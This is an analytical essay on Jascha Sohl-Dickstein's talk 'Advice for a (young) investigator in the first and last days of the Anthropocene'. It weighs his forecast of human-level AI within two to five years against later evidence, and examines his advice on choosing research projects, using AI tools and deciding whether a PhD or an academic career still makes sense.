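# Sohl-Dickstein's "Advice for a (young) investigator in the first and last days of the Anthropocene"

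## The talk and its forecast of human-level AI

*Advice for a (young) investigator in the first and last days of the Anthropocene* (2025) is a talk for early-career scientists by Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a research scientist at the AI company Anthropic. He argues that AI will probably overtake the best humans at every intellectual task within two to five years, and that anyone who believes this should choose projects, jobs and causes accordingly.

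Sohl-Dickstein earned his PhD at UC Berkeley and did a postdoc at Stanford. He is one of the main inventors of diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise back into data step by step and underlie most AI image generators. He worked at Google's AI labs, Google Brain and Google DeepMind, before joining Anthropic. He therefore sees the newest models early, but he also works for a company that sells them, and a listener may fairly keep both facts in mind.

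The title plays on an 1897 book of advice by the Spanish neuroscientist Santiago Ramón y Cajal. It also refers to the Anthropocene, a proposed geological epoch, beginning around 1950, in which human activity leaves its mark on the rocks. Sohl-Dickstein mentions a sixth mass extinction and the radioactive traces of nuclear tests. Geologists declined in 2024 to make the Anthropocene a formal epoch, but his argument doesn't depend on its formal status. He suggests that humans may soon stop being the main intellects driving change on the planet, which would make the epoch very short. He admits that he chose the idea partly because he likes the title.

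Sohl-Dickstein gave the earliest recorded versions of the talk in August 2025, at Harvard on the 12th and at MIT on the 15th. The Harvard announcement drew an unsolicited email that read, in full, "what a batshit crazy abstract". He posted slides and speaker notes on X that September. In April 2026 he gave the talk at a workshop on science after AGI at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The programme of Stanford Data Science's 2026 Conference on Physics and AI (PAI26) lists it for June 12, and the recording of that version drew wide attention in October.

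### The forecast and the case for it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that outperforms the best humans on all intellectual tasks. Sohl-Dickstein counts anything a person can do at a computer or in a paper notebook as an intellectual task, but not physical work. His forecast of two to five years from August 2025 puts AGI between the summer of 2027 and the summer of 2030. He distinguishes what AI will be able to do from what people will do with it, and he told the MIT audience that he was much less confident about its use than about its capability.

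In his slides, Sohl-Dickstein reports the range as the consensus in San Francisco's AI laboratories rather than calculating it himself. Even people there with "long" AI timelines (estimates of how long it will be until AGI exists) mean ten to thirty years. He contrasts this with biotechnology, his wife's field, where researchers asked whether falling cancer rates will reach zero list the reasons why it is harder than the graph suggests. AI researchers, he says, see no obvious obstacle. Their agreement is some evidence for the forecast, since they know their own unpublished results. But people who expect AI to stall are less likely to take jobs at these companies, so the agreement partly reflects who works there.

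Sohl-Dickstein's numerical case begins with computing power. A brain has between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ synapses, and eighty years last about 2.5 × 10⁹ seconds. If every synapse performs one elementary operation per millisecond, a brain performs between 2.5 × 10²⁶ and 2.5 × 10²⁷ operations in a lifetime. He uses a round figure of 10²⁷, slightly above the largest training run at the time of the talk. When a listener suggested multiplying by the billions of people alive, he replied that each brain inherits very little information from evolution. The human genome compresses to about 700 megabytes, of which at most a few hundred concern the development of the nervous system.

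He called the match suggestive, and added that this much computation was not sufficient for intelligence and probably not necessary either. Later evidence supports his caution. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that the company had trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with under 10²⁶ operations. That is less than a tenth of the brain figure. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms. The brain estimate therefore can't be used to predict when human-level AI will arrive, because models have improved quickly while staying well below it.

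Sohl-Dickstein leans harder on the work of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes with a stated success rate. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* sets out the method. Skilled people first do a set of tasks, mostly in software, against the clock. The model then attempts the same tasks, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

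p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b log t))

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the time a person needs to do the task, and a and b are fitted for each model. The 50% horizon is the value of t at which p equals one half, which is e^(a/b). At the time of the talk, METR estimated that this horizon was doubling about every seven months. Sohl-Dickstein called the trend compelling "if you believe in straight lines on log plots".

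He then turned to benchmarks, the tests researchers use to compare models. AI took until 2015 to reach human level on benchmarks released in 1998, but only until 2023 on those released in 2019. He helped organise a large benchmark called BIG-bench, and other researchers claimed superhuman results on parts of it before he and his colleagues had published their paper. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, models went from guessing in 2023 to beating PhD students in the relevant field about two and a half years later.

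Sohl-Dickstein cites Hugh Zhang and colleagues' *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) as evidence that models have not simply memorised the answers. The researchers wrote new problems in the style of a well-known public set and compared models' scores on the two. The strongest models did about equally well on both, while several weaker families did worse on the new problems. The result is evidence against memorisation only for the leading models, and only on school arithmetic. The International Mathematical Olympiad is better evidence because its problems are new each year. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores working in ordinary language; by Sohl-Dickstein's count, 72 human contestants also did. When a listener pointed out that both systems had failed on the same problem, Sohl-Dickstein had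 no explanation.

His last piece of evidence is a pair of surveys. Katja Grace and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), asked researchers who had published at the main AI conferences when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median date for a 50% chance was 2047, down from 2060 in the survey a year earlier. (At MIT Sohl-Dickstein gave the dates from memory as about 2045 and 2065; his slide has the correct thirteen-year drop.) The same survey also asked when every occupation would be fully automatable, and the median was 2116. Changing the wording moved the median by about seventy years, far more than a year of progress did. That makes the surveys poor evidence for any particular date, though they are decent evidence that experts were revising towards earlier dates.

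Sohl-Dickstein quotes Rishi Sunak, Barack Obama and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt only to show that serious people discuss AGI in public. In the 2025 quotation, Schmidt predicted that AI would replace the vast majority of programmers within a year. Sohl-Dickstein said at the time that this went further than he would. At Stanford in June 2026, he acknowledged that AI had taken over many of programmers' tasks but had not replaced the job as a whole, according to an abridged Chinese translation, Huxiu's *Anthropic科学家：若AGI三年内到来，传统学术职业规划面临重构* (2026).

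### Objections from the audience

Sohl-Dickstein invited interruptions during his talk at MIT, and one listener asked whether models could do well on benchmarks without being very useful. He granted that this was hard to rule out, but said that progress had come on many unrelated tests at once. He said it would be very strange for an ability to be crucial to the world if nobody could measure it, and that anyone who insists such an ability exists has "a high burden of proof".

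Ten months later he had named a missing ability himself. DeepTech's *如果AGI三年内到来，博士还值得读吗？* (2026), a Chinese report on the Stanford version, says he described Claude as a graduate student with great energy and skill who lacks research taste, the sense of which questions deserve work. Asked whether anyone could build a test for taste, he conceded that this would be hard, because people could always deny that the test had captured real taste. This is in tension with his reply at MIT, because if he can recognise a missing ability without a benchmark for it, his critics can too.

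METR has since tried to measure something close to it. In November 2026, METR had models design new AI evaluations and had its own researchers score them, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. The researchers judged none of the evaluations useful. Models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sohl-Dickstein's general reply to claims that AI still cannot do something is that whenever researchers have quantified a failing, models have soon overcome it. Judgement will be a harder case than most, because developers have made their largest gains in coding and mathematics by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct results and works best where a computer can check them.

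Another listener observed that an exponential curve and the early part of an S-shaped one look the same, as people learned during the COVID pandemic. Sohl-Dickstein agreed that the curve must bend, since the volume of space that anyone can reach grows only with the cube of time. The forecast depends on whether it bends before or after AI reaches human level. He thinks physical limits are remote, because energy would become one only at roughly 10,000 times today's consumption. He also cites a study, which DeepTech attributes to the research group Epoch AI, that found clear paths to 10,000 times more computing power for AI within five years. His answer is good on physics but addresses money less well, since growth could slow simply because investors stop paying for it.

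The listener also raised the problem of learning from few examples, saying that a teenager learns to drive in about thirty hours while a self-driving car needs millions. Sohl-Dickstein accepted that training on broad data is far less efficient than human learning, but said this "kind of doesn't matter if it works".

Sohl-Dickstein answered those who wanted AGI defined with the history of flight. In 1901 a machine glided 100 metres, and in 1902 another glided 180. In 1903 a powered machine flew in a straight line for 59 seconds before crashing. A 1904 flight lasted five minutes and included steering, and a controlled flight in 1905 lasted 38 minutes. One could argue at length about which of these counts as a flying machine, but nobody cares today, and he expects arguments about AGI to end the same way. The economist Tyler Cowen (2026), in *Human Life in a Post-AGI World*, similarly observes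 that AI lies on a continuum and therefore doubts that AGI is well defined, though he fully accepts that very powerful AI is possible. The flight analogy shows that a fuzzy boundary is no reason to expect slow progress, but it does not support the forecast of AGI in two to five years. For that forecast to be shown wrong in the sixth year, someone must say beforehand what would count as AGI.

### How the dated predictions have fared

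In August 2025, Sohl-Dickstein extended METR's trend line and expected a model to be able to do a full day of intellectual work with a 50% success rate in early 2027, and with a higher success rate perhaps in 2028.

The leading model that month was OpenAI's GPT-5. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), posted on the forum LessWrong, gives METR's figures for it as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. To reach an eight-hour working day, the 50% figure had to double 1.8 times, which at seven months per doubling would take until about September 2026. The 80% figure had to double 4.3 times, which would take until early 2028. His dates therefore followed the trend, and were slightly cautious at the 50% level.

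On METR's central estimate, models passed the eight-hour mark nearly a year ahead of Sohl-Dickstein's date. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR, reported in March 2026 that it had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, up from about five for its predecessor, released two and a half months earlier. In January she had guessed 24 hours for the end of the year, but by March she thought that much too low. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, so that measurement alone does not prove that the model had reached eight hours.

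The main cause of the early arrival is a shorter doubling time. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put it at around 210 days over the long run, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Newsroom America gives four months. In June 2026, Sohl-Dickstein told his Stanford audience, according to Huxiu's translation, that horizons had grown about tenfold in under a year and had exceeded his own forecast.

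How much this proves depends on what the horizon measures. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), a January revision with longer tasks, METR acknowledged that few tasks remained that the latest models could not do. In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that the capabilities are getting harder to measure. The statistician William Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without METR's assumption that difficulty for an AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. He found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, and rises almost linearly elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. This weakens the straight line as a law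 of nature but not the recent results, because everything since GPT-5 lies beyond the easy range, and models have progressed faster through the harder one.

Sohl-Dickstein's prediction was also broader than the measure he based it on, since METR timed mostly software tasks and he spoke of intellectual labour in general. The prediction has come true for software, but given METR's November findings on judgement, nobody can yet say that it has come true for a day's work in every field.

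His clearest success is in mathematics. At MIT in August 2025, he thought it "quite likely" that models would solve open theoretical problems within about six months. In June 2026, again in Huxiu's translation, he said that over roughly the past seven months AI had begun to solve some of the problems left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, which would mean it started around November 2025, about three months after the prediction. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (May 2026). In September, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026), OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem on the equations of fluid flow, one of the seven Millennium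 Prize problems, though mathematicians dispute the credit for the method. A sceptic in August 2025 could object that an Olympiad is a school competition with known answers, but that objection doesn't apply to these results. Mathematics is still the field where answers are easiest to check, so success there is weaker evidence about fields where checking is hard.

He also suspected that a new expert survey would put the median forecast for AGI in the early 2030s. Checking this would require repeating the survey, but he said at MIT that the organisation behind it had stopped conducting such surveys.

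### Slower and faster timelines

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan offer a rival view in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they argue that changes in people and organisations will set the pace of its effects more than capability will. Sohl-Dickstein could accept much of this, since his forecast is about capability and he told the MIT audience that there might still be tenured professors for centuries. His forecast conflicts more with their claim of a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. If they are right, trends in software and mathematics are little help in predicting when AI will match the best scientists at choosing what to study. Newsroom America reports that METR's November results did not surprise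 Kapoor, who also thought much more work was needed.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has moved in the opposite direction. Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said superintelligence was most of a decade away or more. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030, which falls inside Sohl-Dickstein's range. The speed of progress in mathematics was a major reason for the change. Patel and the three academics draw on much the same evidence but disagree about how far success on checkable problems carries over to other problems.

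The researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate Patel published that month, Erdil gave a median of 2040 for full automation. That is a stricter milestone than AGI, since an economy can take years to adopt what machines can already do, so he and Sohl-Dickstein disagree less than it appears from their dates. Erdil also gave about a 20% chance that AI would improve itself explosively and surpass every human expert before 2029. A young scientist who trusts these forecasts has to plan for a long career in a changing profession, with a roughly one-in-five chance that human-level AI arrives in the first half of Sohl-Dickstein's range.

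## Choosing a research project while AI improves

Sohl-Dickstein's main rule is that a research project must finish faster than AI improves. He asks scientists to imagine working hard for two years and making a real advance, only to find that anyone can now get the same result by asking a foundation model, a large AI model trained on broad data and usable for many tasks. Had they waited two years to start, he says, they could have done the project in three days. He concludes that scientists should prefer targeted projects in fairly large collaborations, which move quickly, to slow, independent exploration. In a talk at MIT, he called the loss of open-ended exploration "horrifying" but probably unavoidable.

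Sohl-Dickstein borrowed his title from Ramón y Cajal's *Advice for a Young Investigator*, which gives nearly the opposite advice. Cajal thought slow minds served science as well as quick ones, because scientists are judged by the quality of their work rather than its speed. He wanted researchers to concentrate fully on one problem for months or years. He wrote that a photographic plate exposed for hours reveals stars that nobody can see through the most powerful telescope, and that long concentration likewise makes a hard problem clearer. Some graduates feared that earlier scientists had already made all the important discoveries. He replied in *The Most Important Scientific Problems Have Yet to Be Solved*, an excerpt from the book, that "no problems have been exhausted; instead, men have been exhausted by the problems".

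Cajal complained that research had become "frantic", with scholars in Paris, Berlin, London and Vienna taking up each new idea almost at once. He advised carrying on anyway. Marie Curie learned that a rival had announced the radioactivity of thorium shortly before her, but she kept testing other substances and discovered radium. Cajal's rivals, however, had abilities similar to his own, so by being patient he risked little more than losing priority. If Sohl-Dickstein is right, AI becomes more capable every few months, and a long project begun today may find nothing that a short one won't find next year.

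### Does it pay to wait?

In *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues (1999) worked out, half in jest, when astronomers should start a long computation. The computing power that a fixed budget could buy was doubling every 18 months, so an astronomer could either start at once or wait and buy a faster machine later. The same arithmetic applies to a research project if AI tools speed up all of it.

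Suppose a project needs T months of work at today's speed, and tools double that speed every d months. A researcher who waits s months, and then keeps the tools she starts with, finishes after this many months:

s + T · 2^(−s/d)

The first day of delay adds one day of waiting and removes T · ln 2 / d days of work. Waiting therefore leads to an earlier finish only if T is greater than d / ln 2. The delay that gives the earliest finish is (d / ln 2) · ln(T · ln 2 / d). If d is seven months, METR's estimate of the doubling time for its time horizon, the threshold is about 10 months. For a two-year project, the best delay is then about 8.7 months, and the researcher finishes after 1.57 years instead of two.

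Most scientists can change tools during a project, though, because a subscriber to an AI service can switch to each new model as it comes out. If she upgrades continuously, the work she has completed by month t is (d / ln 2) · (2^(t/d) − 1). She completes two years' worth of work after about 1.02 years. Waiting to start can't make her finish sooner, because any work she does early is work she doesn't have to do later. Waiting does reduce her effort, as the last column shows.

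| Researcher | Starts (month) | Finishes (month) | Months of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps her first tools, starts now | 0 | 24.0 | 24.0 |
| Keeps her first tools, waits | 8.7 | 18.8 | 10.1 |
| Upgrades as she goes, starts now | 0 | 12.3 | 12.3 |
| Upgrades as she goes, waits | 8.7 | 15.7 | 7.0 |

On his slides, Sohl-Dickstein writes that if a project is slower than the exponential, "it's better to wait". For a researcher who can upgrade, that is true only if she has something better to do in the meantime. Competition is a stronger reason for his rule. Under the same assumptions, a rival who starts on the day she finishes needs only 5.4 months to reach the same result. By starting now, she therefore gains a lead of 5.4 months, and she should first ask whether anyone will benefit from having the result that much sooner.

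Sohl-Dickstein's own example, in which two years' work takes only three days after a two-year wait, assumes much faster progress. Speed would have to rise about 243-fold, doubling every three months. With a seven-month doubling time, the work would still take about ten weeks, and with the four months of METR's more recent trend, about eleven days. Both doubling times are only rough proxies, because a scientist's work may not speed up as fast as time horizons grow.

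These calculations also assume that AI improves at the same rate whatever scientists do. Phillip Isola, who runs a lab at MIT, disputes that in *On the Value of Doing a PhD in the Age of AI* (2026). He tells students who expect next year's AI to do their work better that their work might be needed to build it. If every AI researcher waited, the doubling time would lengthen and the wait would gain them little. His argument is strongest for the AI students he addresses. A marine biologist who waits does not slow AI progress, and even in AI, one student's absence matters little if others would have done the same work.

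Isola also argues that human understanding can't be hurried, and he expects becoming an expert in a subject to take about as many hours as it used to, or slightly fewer with the new tools. Suppose half of the two-year project is reading and thinking that no tool can shorten. The researcher should start now and do that half first. A year later her tools are more than three times as fast, so the remaining half, which would have taken a year with today's tools, takes under four months. The project still takes at least a year however good the tools become, so Cajal's advice to be patient applies again. This argument holds only while the result depends on a person understanding it. Isola thinks people will keep a role in research, whereas Sohl-Dickstein forecasts that machines will soon do the reading and thinking better than people.

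### Working with the growth of computing power

Sohl-Dickstein also tells scientists to keep in mind the bitter lesson, the computer scientist Richard Sutton's 2019 observation that general methods that exploit more computation eventually beat hand-crafted ones. His example is image recognition, where researchers at leading universities spent entire careers hand-designing the features a program should look for in a picture. Others then trained larger models on more data, and Sohl-Dickstein thinks none of the earlier work matters today.

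Sohl-Dickstein advises scientists to avoid problems that scale alone will solve, and to choose work that gains value as models improve. On his slides, he says that work should still matter after intelligence is "too cheap to meter". Such work includes foundational datasets, experiments that are hard to repeat, and algorithms whose benefits grow at least in proportion to scale. It also includes questions, practices and framings that later researchers adopt, because these change the direction of a field. One example of a foundational dataset is ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs published in 2009 and used for image recognition. It became more useful as models grew, because they could learn more from it.

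Avoiding problems that scale will solve is poor advice when an early result would help people now. Isola describes a student working on cancer diagnosis who hears that AI will cure cancer in N years. Many people will fall ill in those years, and the cure may take ten times as long as predicted. Isola credits Sohl-Dickstein with a similar argument, that someone who expects AGI should focus on short-term impact. Both think a project can be worth doing even if AI later makes it obsolete, as long as it does some good before then.

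### The rubric

Sohl-Dickstein chooses his projects with a five-part rubric, which he says is only partly informed by AGI. A hypothetical doctoral student in marine biology could apply the rubric to a plan to spend two years writing software that identifies reef fish from underwater sound recordings.

The first criterion in the rubric is positive impact, meaning how much good the project would do if it worked perfectly, and whether it would still do that good by the time it was finished. A small project is acceptable as a step towards a larger goal, but an ambitious project is likely to fail if nobody can break it into steps. The student's software would clearly help conservation agencies by letting them survey reefs cheaply, but within two years a general model may be able to identify the fish from a simple request.

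The bitter lesson counts against the software for the same reason, but it favours the recordings, because no future model can go back and record how a reef sounded during this summer's heatwave. So the student decides instead to record forty reefs every week through the season, have divers count the fish, and publish the sounds and counts together. The recording takes a whole season however good AI gets, so a later rival with a newer model could not do this part faster.

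Opportunity cost covers the time and effort a project takes, how much of the work she could reuse if it failed, and how soon she would know whether the idea was good. She can use her underwater microphones in other studies, and after a month on one reef she will know whether the sounds match the divers' counts.

She judges her comparative advantage by asking why she in particular should do the project. Her group has a boat, diving permits and people who can tell the fish apart. Sohl-Dickstein warns scientists against counting a clever idea as an advantage, because the idea is very rarely new and success almost always depends on execution.

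Sohl-Dickstein thinks people most neglect redundancy, the extent to which others would produce the same result at about the same time without you. If everyone who hears about a project agrees that it sounds good, he calls it "a terrible project", since perhaps ten other groups are already doing it. Publishing first doesn't help, because the world ends up where it would have been anyway. He acknowledges that companies must sometimes do what their competitors are doing. The student's software is more redundant than the reef work, because many groups could write the software but few will be on those forty reefs this summer.

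Cajal minded duplication much less than Sohl-Dickstein does. He thought it a thousand times better to risk repeating a discovery than to give up experimenting, and said that a beginner who independently reaches a recently published result should gain confidence from it. Cajal was thinking of how scientists develop, while Sohl-Dickstein is thinking of what changes in the world. The rubric also leaves out a scientific use of duplication, which is that a second group's matching result is evidence that the first was right.

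Sohl-Dickstein advises a scientist to choose a weirder project than the one she has in mind. The best projects are ones she can clearly justify but that make people look at her oddly for the first few minutes. For example, a student might record reefs that look dead, guessing that returning animals can be heard before divers see them. Sohl-Dickstein reasons that people judge a career by its best few projects, so a small chance of a large success is worth more than an obvious next step.

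This reasoning works best for someone who has many attempts. If each weird project has a one-in-ten chance of success, ten of them give a 65% chance that at least one succeeds. A scientist with only two to five years left to contribute can complete two to six ten-month projects, which lowers that chance to between 19% and 47%. Science as a whole may still gain if many people take on such projects, but most of those with so little time will never have one succeed. The advice also fits badly with Sohl-Dickstein's preference for large collaborations, because the leader of a weird project must recruit colleagues who think it odd.

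### Using AI tools without handing over the thinking

Sohl-Dickstein urges scientists to use AI tools even where they are awkward, as early cars were while still being better than horses. He recommends using AI to brainstorm, criticise drafts, write code and analyse data. He also finds that getting good work out of a model takes much the same skill as supervising a graduate student, since both require setting clear tasks at the right level of detail.

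By June 2026, according to Huxiu's translation, Sohl-Dickstein used Claude every day and hardly wrote or even read code. He gave the model a broad question, looked at the plots it produced and decided what to do next, whereas a year earlier he had needed to check every detail. But he tells scientists never to let AI write a first draft, because he believes writing is thinking and anyone who outsources one outsources the other. He suggests asking AI for objections and feedback instead.

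Sohl-Dickstein compares AI's effect on writing code to the move from punched cards to Python. He says students must still understand what their code does and question the results, for instance by checking that the plots are consistent. Both are easier for someone who learned by writing such code than for a student who never has.

The broadest evidence on how AI tools affect science comes from *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu et al., *Nature*, 2026). Hao, Xu and colleagues trained a language model to identify, from titles and abstracts, which of 41.3 million natural-science papers from 1980 to 2025 had used AI. Measured against experts' labels, the model had an F1 score of 0.875; this score accounts for both missed papers and false alarms, and its maximum is 1. The model identified about 311,000 papers that used AI, or 0.75% of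 the total. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times more papers a year and received 4.84 times more citations than those who didn't. Junior scientists who used AI came to lead a project after 7.33 years on average, compared with 8.70 for the others.

To measure the breadth of research, Hao and colleagues used another language model to place each paper in a mathematical space where papers on similar subjects lie close together. Samples of AI papers were 4.63% less spread out than samples of other papers, and this narrowing appeared in more than 70% of over 200 subfields. Scientists also engaged with one another's work 22% less. The researchers conclude that AI draws work towards the areas with the most data.

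For an individual scientist, these results support Sohl-Dickstein's advice to use the tools, though more productive scientists may have been quicker to adopt them. Hao and colleagues found that the advantage held among scientists with similar early careers, which reduces this doubt but doesn't remove it. The narrowing suggests a risk of redundant work, because a scientist who chooses problems where AI works best will find others already working on them. Most of the papers used older machine-learning methods to classify data and find patterns, so they provide little evidence about chatbots, although early results from the chatbot years look similar.

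AI doesn't inevitably narrow the range of subjects scientists study, either. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, studied AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. After its release, basic research on proteins whose structure had been unknown rose by 15 to 40% relative to research on proteins whose structure was already known. AlphaFold supplied the missing information, which made neglected proteins easier to study. Hill and Stein found no such shift in early drug development.

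The rubric relies on a person to choose the project. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, tested whether models can take over part of that judgement, namely deciding which experiment to run next and what to conclude from it. They wrote eight open-ended AI research problems, such as selecting training data. A model or a human expert proposed experiments for each problem, and the same separate AI agent wrote the code and ran the experiments in every attempt. Each attempt had up to 40 hours on a single AI chip. They recruited 24 experts, at least two per problem, and compared 20 models with the best expert attempt on each problem.

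Their main measure is the computing time the expert needed to reach a given score, divided by the time the model needed. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 this ratio was 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it chose experiments more than twice as efficiently as the best experts. The efficiency of the leading models has doubled every 3.0 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. Sohl-Dickstein's three-day example also requires a doubling time of three months, but the measured rate applies only to computing time. The quality of the models' final results has doubled every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration.

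Jaffe and Sherburn also had an AI model search the literature to judge how original the work was. The search found no component that was new to the field in 540 of the models' submissions or in the experts' submissions, so the problems may not have required invention. In the transcripts the researchers reviewed, models were worse than the experts at telling a real improvement from chance, and one leading model rarely repeated an experiment to check. When the researchers withheld the scoring method on four problems, the efficiency of the two models they tested roughly halved, though with so few problems the drop could be due to chance.

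Jaffe and Sherburn gave everyone a ready-made problem, so they did not test how people choose a problem, which is what the rubric is meant to guide. But in their study, an attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average and an expert's cost $9,123, so a well-defined problem with a quick, reliable score is a poor choice for a young scientist's two-year project.

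## Whether a PhD and an academic career still make sense

A conversation with a graduate student prompted Sohl-Dickstein to give the talk. The student told him, "I think we're going to have AGI in 3 years", and later described a plan to finish a PhD in two years, take a postdoc and then apply for faculty jobs. Sohl-Dickstein argues that people who believe over beers that AI will transform the world should also act on that belief when they plan their lives. He doesn't know what an academic's job will look like in ten or twenty years, and he warns in his slides that a scientist's current career path may disappear.

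The student was being inconsistent if "in 3 years" was a certainty, because applying for faculty jobs afterwards would then make little sense. But if it was a best guess, with even odds of AGI coming earlier or later, the student also needed a plan for the later dates. The table shows how likely each step of the plan is to come before AGI if the chance of AGI arriving is the same every year. It gives figures for the student's estimate and for an even-odds date 14 years away, around 2040.

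| Step | Years from now | Before AGI, if even odds at 3 years | Before AGI, if even odds at 14 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finishes the PhD | 2 | 63% | 91% |
| Finishes a three-year postdoc | 5 | 31% | 78% |
| Gets tenure six years later | 11 | 8% | 58% |

The student estimates that they will probably finish the PhD before AGI arrives but almost certainly won't have tenure by then. Pursuing an academic career could still be rational. If AGI would make every career equally worthless, the choice between careers matters only if AGI comes late, so the student should plan for that case. Sohl-Dickstein himself allows that an academic job might also survive the arrival of AGI. His criticism is fairer if the student never asked what else to do with the years before AGI. A student who has compared a postdoc with the alternatives for those years and still prefers the postdoc is not being inconsistent.

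### Does disruption make boldness pay?

Sohl-Dickstein thinks people often choose work that excites them slightly less because they are more certain to succeed at it. He argues that AI makes this a bad trade because it creates a minimum level of risk that no choice can avoid, so a scientist who takes the safer path gives up reward for little added safety. In his slides, he advises scientists to "try for the best option" instead.

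A simple calculation doesn't support this. Suppose a safe path offers a 90% chance of a success worth 1, and a bold path a 20% chance of a success worth 4. The safe path is better, with an expected value of 0.9 against 0.8. If there is also a 50% chance that AI wipes out the success on either path, the values fall to 0.45 and 0.40, and the safe path is still better. A risk common to both paths shrinks both values by the same proportion, so it can't reverse their order. The same is true for someone who dislikes risk, as long as disruption would leave her equally badly off on both paths.

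The bold path becomes the better choice if disruption threatens the safe path more. Suppose the safe path pays off later and has only a 50% chance of surviving until then, while the bold path pays off soon and has a 90% chance. The safe path is then worth 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 and the bold one 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. With these payoffs, the bold path is worth more whenever the safe path's chance of survival is less than eight-ninths of the bold path's. If disruption is equally likely every year and has a 50% chance of happening within three years, the bold path is worth more once the safe one pays off about six months later than the bold one. If disruption has a 50% chance of happening within 14 years, that gap has to be about 2.4 years.

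Sohl-Dickstein's argument therefore works only with a premise about timing, and that premise favours early rewards rather than bold choices. A faculty career is risky and its rewards come late, whereas a salaried job at an AI company is fairly safe and pays immediately. With the premise added, the argument still supports leaving academia, but it no longer supports taking risks for their own sake.

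AI may also threaten a scientist's savings or her family's income, whichever career she picks. Christian Gollier and John Pratt (1996), in *Risk Vulnerability and the Tempering Effect of Background Risk*, worked out when such an independent risk makes people more cautious about other risks. A background risk with an average value of zero or less has this effect if a person's absolute risk aversion (roughly what she would pay to avoid a small gamble of fixed size) falls as she gets richer, and falls ever more slowly. Many standard models of preferences meet this condition.

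For example, a researcher might have a partner who earns 3 units a year, and a choice between a safe job that pays 1 and a bold one that pays either 2.4 or nothing, with even odds. If she values household income by its logarithm, the safe job is as good to her as a guaranteed household income of 4.00 and the bold one as good as 4.02, so she chooses the bold job. If AI then makes her partner's income equally likely to be 1 or 5, the average is still 3, but the safe job is now as good as a guaranteed 3.46 and the bold one only 3.35, so she chooses the safe job. Sohl-Dickstein's advice suits her less well than it suits a scientist with savings that AI doesn't threaten.

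### Academia or industry

Sohl-Dickstein, like many academics, now works in industry. On his slides he lists the reasons for moving: more leverage on the future, more access to cutting-edge problems, more resources and, in brackets, more money. He advises those who stay in academia to do something they can't do elsewhere. The reef recordings in the earlier example might qualify, since an AI company would have little reason to pay for a season of diving.

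He suggests that undecided readers ask what they want from research, such as love of science, fame, money, good colleagues or positive impact, and compare academia with their best alternative, such as a startup, advocacy or more time with family. He also asks whether they would choose differently if this were their last job, and whether they are in a "holding pattern" for a future career. The last question is the most useful for the student with the three-year timeline, because a postdoc taken only to qualify for a professorship is a holding pattern, while one taken for the research itself is worth something even if the professorship never comes.

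At MIT, Sohl-Dickstein predicted that AI would let the top few per cent of people in any field do far more, so demand for them would soar before it "drops to almost nothing". A PhD could be a very good investment for someone who reaches that level before demand peaks. But he didn't say when that would be, and most students will never be in the top few per cent.

Isola disputes the claim about leverage. He tells doctoral students in AI that they arguably have more influence on the future working in public than in secret. Sohl-Dickstein's own career supports this. He published the founding paper on diffusion models in 2015, while at Stanford, and both companies and universities built on it. Several of his examples of small choices with huge consequences, including an email standard, a human cell line and the Linux operating system, also spread because people shared them freely.

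On the other hand, a researcher inside a company can study models that outsiders never see and change a product that millions of people use. A scientist with a general method probably gains more by publishing it, but fixing a flaw in the newest model requires working at the company that built it. Sohl-Dickstein, who works at one of these companies, leaves the value of publishing out of the comparison.

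### The case for finishing the PhD

Isola's best argument is that PhD students can change direction. Students ask him how they can begin a five-year journey when the world will change so much. He answers that a doctoral student's job is to seek the frontier of knowledge, and "If the frontier changes, you get to change with it." A PhD can therefore be a series of short projects instead of one long project that AI may overtake, which is compatible with Sohl-Dickstein's rule about project length. But many students can't change direction so freely, because a supervisor's grant pays for a particular project.

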